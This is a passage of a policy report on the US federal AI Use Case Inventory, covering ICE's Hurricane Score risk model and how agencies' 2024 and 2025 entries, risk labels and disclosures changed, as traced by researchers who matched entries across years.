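According to the 2025 entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ICE trained the model on closed cases to find patterns associated with absconding. During a periodic case review, an officer or analyst entered what ICE already knew about the person, and the model returned a score from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest risk. Officers could consider the score when deciding whether to tighten or relax the person's supervision, including the monitoring technology. The inputs included how many violations the person had, how long they had been in the program and whether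 they had a travel document, according to a letter from Hysen to an immigrant rights group that Fortune (2024) reported on.

M-24-10 led to at least one change in how ICE tested the model. Hysen wrote that his review found ICE was not testing it enough for bias. His team and ICE then compared the model's scores with who actually absconded, and found that its accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. He concluded that the model met every requirement, and ICE agreed to keep testing it.

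Hysen published no accuracy figures, sample sizes or threshold for a "meaningful" difference, so outsiders cannot check the result. The model could also be similarly accurate across groups but still inaccurate overall. The scores could affect the outcomes used to test them, since closer supervision might prevent some people from absconding.

ICE changed several answers between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, as Das and colleagues found.

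| Subject | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rights-impacting | High-impact, the category that replaced it |
| Stated risks | False positives and bias | False positives |
| Response to the risks | Error analysis in testing and performance monitoring | Officers use the score as one of many factors |
| Demographic variables | Included country of origin | Sex or gender, and age |
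| Contesting the outcome | An established fallback and escalation process | No appeal |

The change to the last answer matters most to the people affected. For 2025, ICE chose the option that "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" ruled out an appeal, without specifying which of the three applied. It may have abolished an appeal process, or decided that the process it reported in 2024 had never covered the score. ICE may also have removed country of origin from the model, or only corrected the list of variables. Neither entry explains the changes. Tech Policy Press reported that, according to the inventory, DHS would not notify people or their attorneys of the score, so they might not have known there was one to contest.

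DHS left a related ICE tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, out of the inventory. After an arrest, the tool recommends certain detention decisions, including whether to detain someone, based on factors such as criminal history and community ties. Hysen concluded that it was not AI under M-24-10 because it only automated rules written by people. The public therefore got answers about a model that informed levels of supervision, but not about this tool.

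ICE retired Hurricane Score in the inventory update that DHS posted in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop she guessed that the model had not helped ICE as the agency intended. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication. The 2025 entry gave readers little reason to expect the retirement, since ICE had reported completed testing, an impact assessment, a review by the chief AI officer and sufficient monitoring.

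## What studies found by matching entries across years

Readers can see the changes to the Hurricane Score entry only by comparing the 2024 and 2025 answers. Das and colleagues made this comparison for more than a thousand entries in their November 2026 study, and Brookings had made a simpler one that April. Both studies help readers interpret the 2024 data by showing which reported plans and risk labels lasted and how agencies treated the same question a year later.

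### How Das and colleagues matched the entries

Without identifiers in the public 2024 file, Das and colleagues had to match entries by their text. They compared entries only within the same agency and ignored differences in capital letters, punctuation and the word "AI" in titles. They then took four steps:

1. They linked entries whose titles were the same, which gave 1,126 matches between 2024 and 2025. Another 18 matches had repeated titles that the bureau names told apart. In 18 more, one title was the beginning of the other, as with the National Archives search tool.
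2. They gave every possible pair of the remaining entries a similarity score from 0 to 1.
3. They used a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score within each agency. This prevented two entries from 2024 from claiming the same entry from 2025.
4. Das reviewed the 186 pairs that scored above a minimum and accepted 170 of them.

The similarity score gave most weight to the title:

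Score = 0.72 × title similarity + 0.20 × description similarity + 0.08 × bureau similarity

A pair of entries reached human review only if it scored at least 0.48 and had either a title similarity of at least 0.50 or somewhat less similar titles with fairly similar descriptions. Das accepted the match between "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored 0.51 even though their descriptions had nothing in common. Das rejected the match between "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48. With scores this close, a human reader was needed to tell good matches from bad ones.

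The process matched 1,332 entries, 87% of them through the title rules in the first step, so the findings depend little on the exact weights in the formula. As a check, the researchers traced 150 uses from 2023 to 2024 and then to 2025, and compared the results with direct matches between 2023 and 2025. The two methods agreed for 143 uses and conflicted for one.

Missed matches are a bigger problem than false ones. The matched entries make up 62% of the 2024 file, and the other 801 have no known match in the later inventory. Agencies may have ended those uses, but they may also have renamed them, merged them, split them or moved them to another bureau. Das and colleagues therefore did not count unmatched entries as discontinued or new. Matching 2023 entries to 2024 was harder, and they could link only 254 of the 710 entries from 2023.

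### What became of the uses

OMB replaced the five stages of development with four in 2025, so Das and colleagues grouped the 2024 stages to match the new ones. The table leaves out eight entries whose 2024 stage was blank or irregular.

| Stage in 2024 | Matched entries | Not yet in testing in 2025 | In testing or pilot | In operation | Retired | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiated, or in acquisition or development | 543 | 269 | 51 | 75 | 128 | 20 |
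| Implementation and assessment | 171 | 21 | 62 | 51 | 29 | 8 |
| Operation and maintenance | 584 | 16 | 5 | 450 | 80 | 33 |
| Retired | 26 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 21 | 2 |

Of the 584 AI uses that agencies reported as operating in 2024, 450 (77%) were still operating a year later. Of the 543 that had not reached testing in 2024, agencies had put only 75 into operation by 2025 and retired 128, while about half were still waiting for testing. Many of the planned uses counted in the 2024 total will probably never go into operation.

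The number of matched uses in operation hardly changed, from 584 to 579, because about as many left that stage as reached it. Any growth in operational uses between the two inventories must therefore come from unmatched entries, which include both new uses and old ones listed under new names.

Neither file has a column for why a use ended, so the 128 retirements cannot be treated as a count of failures. An agency might retire a tool because it did not work, the project was finished, or another product replaced it.

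### What became of the risk labels

In 2025 agencies could label a use as high-impact, not high-impact, or "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact". They had to justify the last label in writing, but didn't have to explain a plain "not high-impact". Das and colleagues found the following changes.

| Label in 2024 | Matched entries | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but not high-impact | Not high-impact | Blank |
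|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Rights-impacting only | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety-impacting only | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | 1,045 | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |
| Blank or irregular | 15 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Of the 272 uses that agencies labeled as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 228 (84%) were later labeled high-impact and 44 were not. For those 44, agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring or appeals.

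Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries by agency and name, and got nearly the same result. Of the matched uses that had a label, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent one and 32 lost it. Another eight uses gained a label, including some in health care billing and diagnosis. Those that lost it included nine Justice Department law enforcement uses, such as software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to examine first.

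Das and colleagues found more changes in both directions mainly because they matched more entries. The two studies' agreement is good evidence that the result does not depend on one matching method, but weaker evidence about the labeled uses that neither could follow, since both relied heavily on titles to match entries. Das and colleagues could match 272 of the 351 labeled uses in the January file. If the other 79 were all still on the list in 2025, the share of all 351 that kept the label could be anywhere from 65% to 87%.

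The reasons for the changes are often unclear. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses that went straight to "not high-impact", including all those at Veterans Affairs. Justifications were also thin where OMB required them. Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its uses in the "presumed" category, stating that the output was not a principal basis for a significant decision. One of these was LexisNexis Accurint, the records search service for which Justice had left the impact assessment question blank in 2024. Justice described the tool's outputs identically in both years, but under the new label the department no longer had to answer that question.

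Brookings also found that "principal basis" was the stated reason for more than half of the downgrades. It presents the phrase as a new test that replaced the 2024 standard of "control or significantly influence". But M-24-10 already used "a principal basis" in its definitions, so the change in wording explains less of the downgrading than Brookings implies. Some agencies may have just corrected labels they applied too broadly in 2024.

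Other changes look inconsistent. PATTERN, the tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, was labeled rights-impacting in both of its 2024 entries. In 2025 the Office of Justice Programs labeled it high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. Veterans Affairs kept the equivalent label for the Vivid iq ultrasound scanner but dropped it for the Vivid E80/E90/E95, although it reported the same output for both. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization, warned that M-25-21 gave agencies more discretion and made consistent implementation harder.

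Relabeling explains little of the fall in the share of uses marked as risky. According to Brookings, that share fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, when 445 uses were high-impact. Among the matched entries, the number of uses marked as risky fell only from 272 to 249. Most of the decline came from the 2,279 unmatched entries in the 2025 file, only about 9% of which were high-impact.

### What the comparison shows about the 2024 answers

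OMB changed who had to answer which questions, so counting blank cells in each year would be misleading. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026), a study of 8,368 records covering 72 countries, separates information that a government never requested from information that an agency failed to give. Das and colleagues used OMB's instructions and data dictionaries to apply a similar distinction to each entry.

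One example is the GE Logiq E10, an ultrasound scanner that Veterans Affairs had in use in 2025. The department had to state whether the use involved personal information but left the cell blank. It was allowed to leave the impact assessment cell blank because it had labeled the scanner "not high-impact".

Das and colleagues compared answers only for matched entries where the question was required in both years. This left a good number of entries for general questions but very few for questions about risk. Agencies had to report on an impact assessment in both years for only 26 uses. Nine of these had an answer in 2024 and a blank in 2025, which is too small a group to show much about safeguards across the government.

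Two departments account for most of the changes on the general questions. In the table below, a "gain" is a question left blank in 2024 but answered in 2025, and a "loss" is the reverse.

| Question | Entries compared | Gains | Gains at Justice | Losses | Losses at Veterans Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the use involve personal information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| What data does it use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
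| Does it have a security authorization? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

In 2024 the Justice Department left the question about personal information blank for every entry that required an answer, but in 2025 it left none blank. The Department of Veterans Affairs answered the question for nearly all of its entries in 2024 and for none of 159 in 2025. Changes this uniform almost certainly reflect how each department filled in the form rather than changes in hundreds of separate systems.

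Among entries required to answer, the share that reported using personal information rose from 14.5% in 2024 to 22.8% in 2025. Blank answers from Justice lowered the 2024 figure and blank answers from Veterans Affairs lowered the 2025 figure, so the rise does not reliably show that agencies used more personal information in AI.

In 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs left blank three questions it had answered in 2024 about the Care Assessment Needs Score, a model that estimates patients' risk of hospitalization or death. In 2024, it listed the model's data, including medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and social history. It also named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as variables in the model, and stated that the use did not involve personally identifiable information.

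Nothing in the entries suggests that the model itself changed. The 2024 entry is the better source because it shows that the model used race or ethnicity, which the 2025 file does not. The 2024 entry also says that the model involved no personally identifiable information, even though it was built on patients' medical records. The department did not explain this, but it may have meant that it had removed names and other identifiers from the data.

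Answers given in both years can be just as hard to interpret. Interior answered "yes" to the security authorization question for 75% of its matched uses in 2024 and "no" for 88% in 2025. An authorization can cover a larger system that includes the AI, so the department may have read the question differently in 2025. The number of entries that named any demographic variable fell from 65 in 2024 to 36 in 2025, even though blank answers about these variables became less common.

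Some agencies kept editing their lists after submitting them to OMB. FedScoop reported that an April 2026 deadline for applying safeguards to high-impact AI prompted some agencies to change their disclosures. Das and colleagues report that Veterans Affairs later completed its answers about risk for most uses and moved the others to categories that did not require those answers. A question left blank in OMB's combined file for 2025 may therefore be answered on the agency's website.

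### The questions that OMB asked only in 2024

OMB cut the file from 62 columns to 36. Some of the cuts removed only extra columns for explanations, but others ended the public record on a subject.

| Subject asked about only in 2024 | What readers of the 2025 file cannot check |
|---|---|
| Computing resources | Whether developers had the tools and computing power they needed |
| Documentation | Whether the agency had documented the system's performance and intended use for internal review |
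| Action without direct human involvement | Whether a person had to act before the AI's output could affect someone |
| Disparities between demographic groups | Whether the agency looked for unequal performance and tried to correct it |
| Opting out | Whether people could choose a human alternative |

Das and colleagues found that only 17% of the 2024 entries reported complete documentation, while 32% reported limited documentation and 16% none. About one in five of the entries that had to answer reported no central process for obtaining computing infrastructure or no process for requesting computing power. In 2025, agencies often cited staff shortages to justify using AI, but they no longer had to report whether they had the resources to run it properly.

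OMB also replaced contract numbers with vendor names, which makes it harder to find a purchase in other federal records. In the separate file for common commercial tools, each agency reports once for each type of task. The share of agencies that reported using these tools to summarize long reports rose from 39% to 87%. The easier format probably explains part of that increase. The new file has no information on the data or human oversight behind any particular use, even though 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot.

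OMB also made some improvements. It restored the question about AI techniques, this time with a fixed list of answers, added a question about training for the staff who operate high-impact systems, and put identifiers in the public file, although 704 entries had none.

The level of detail had been in doubt since early 2025, when OMB was preparing to replace M-24-10. In a March letter, the Federation of American Scientists and 16 other organizations, including Mozilla, Public Citizen and the National Fair Housing Alliance, urged OMB to keep that detail and asked the administration to give agencies the resources to follow the 2024 guidance. They described the inventory as a policy of the first Trump administration and argued that it helped the public monitor spending, helped agencies identify successful projects and showed companies what the government needed.

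The letter used the growth in reported uses as its main evidence from the inventory. That growth supported keeping a list but did little to show why 62 columns were better than ten. An entry such as the one for the Care Assessment Needs Score would have shown this more directly. In April, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) kept the annual inventory, but OMB later dropped much of the detail that the organizations had wanted to preserve.

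### Comparing the inventory with other records

Other public documents may help where the inventory is blank. *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (Lurie, Fauser, He and colleagues, 2026) compared inventory entries with two kinds of federal notice and matched entries between 2024 and 2025. Das and colleagues describe it as the closest precedent for their own study.

One kind is the system-of-records notice, which agencies use under the Privacy Act of 1974 to describe their activities involving personal information (World Privacy Forum, 2024). The other is the information collection request, which an agency submits to OMB under the Paperwork Reduction Act when it wants to collect information from the public. Most of these requests have nothing to do with AI. For example, one notice in the Federal Register (2026) concerns a safety standard for clothing storage units.

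A privacy notice could supply some of what Justice left out in 2024 by showing what personal information a program holds, but Lurie and colleagues found it difficult to follow a system across the three sources. The sources share no persistent identifiers and describe systems at different levels of detail, and the inventory appears only once a year. A single notice might cover a database that several AI tools use, without naming any of them.

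All of these documents also depend on what agencies choose to write. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), which looks for signs of language model use in government documents, distinguishes stated adoption from observed behavior. Inventories are better at showing which uses an agency formally acknowledges than at showing which offices routinely use AI, though they are more detailed and reliable than text detection. Matching has the same limitation because it compares one self-report with another. To learn why agencies changed their labels and answers, Das and colleagues suggest talking to the civil servants who work with these systems and to the people the systems affect.
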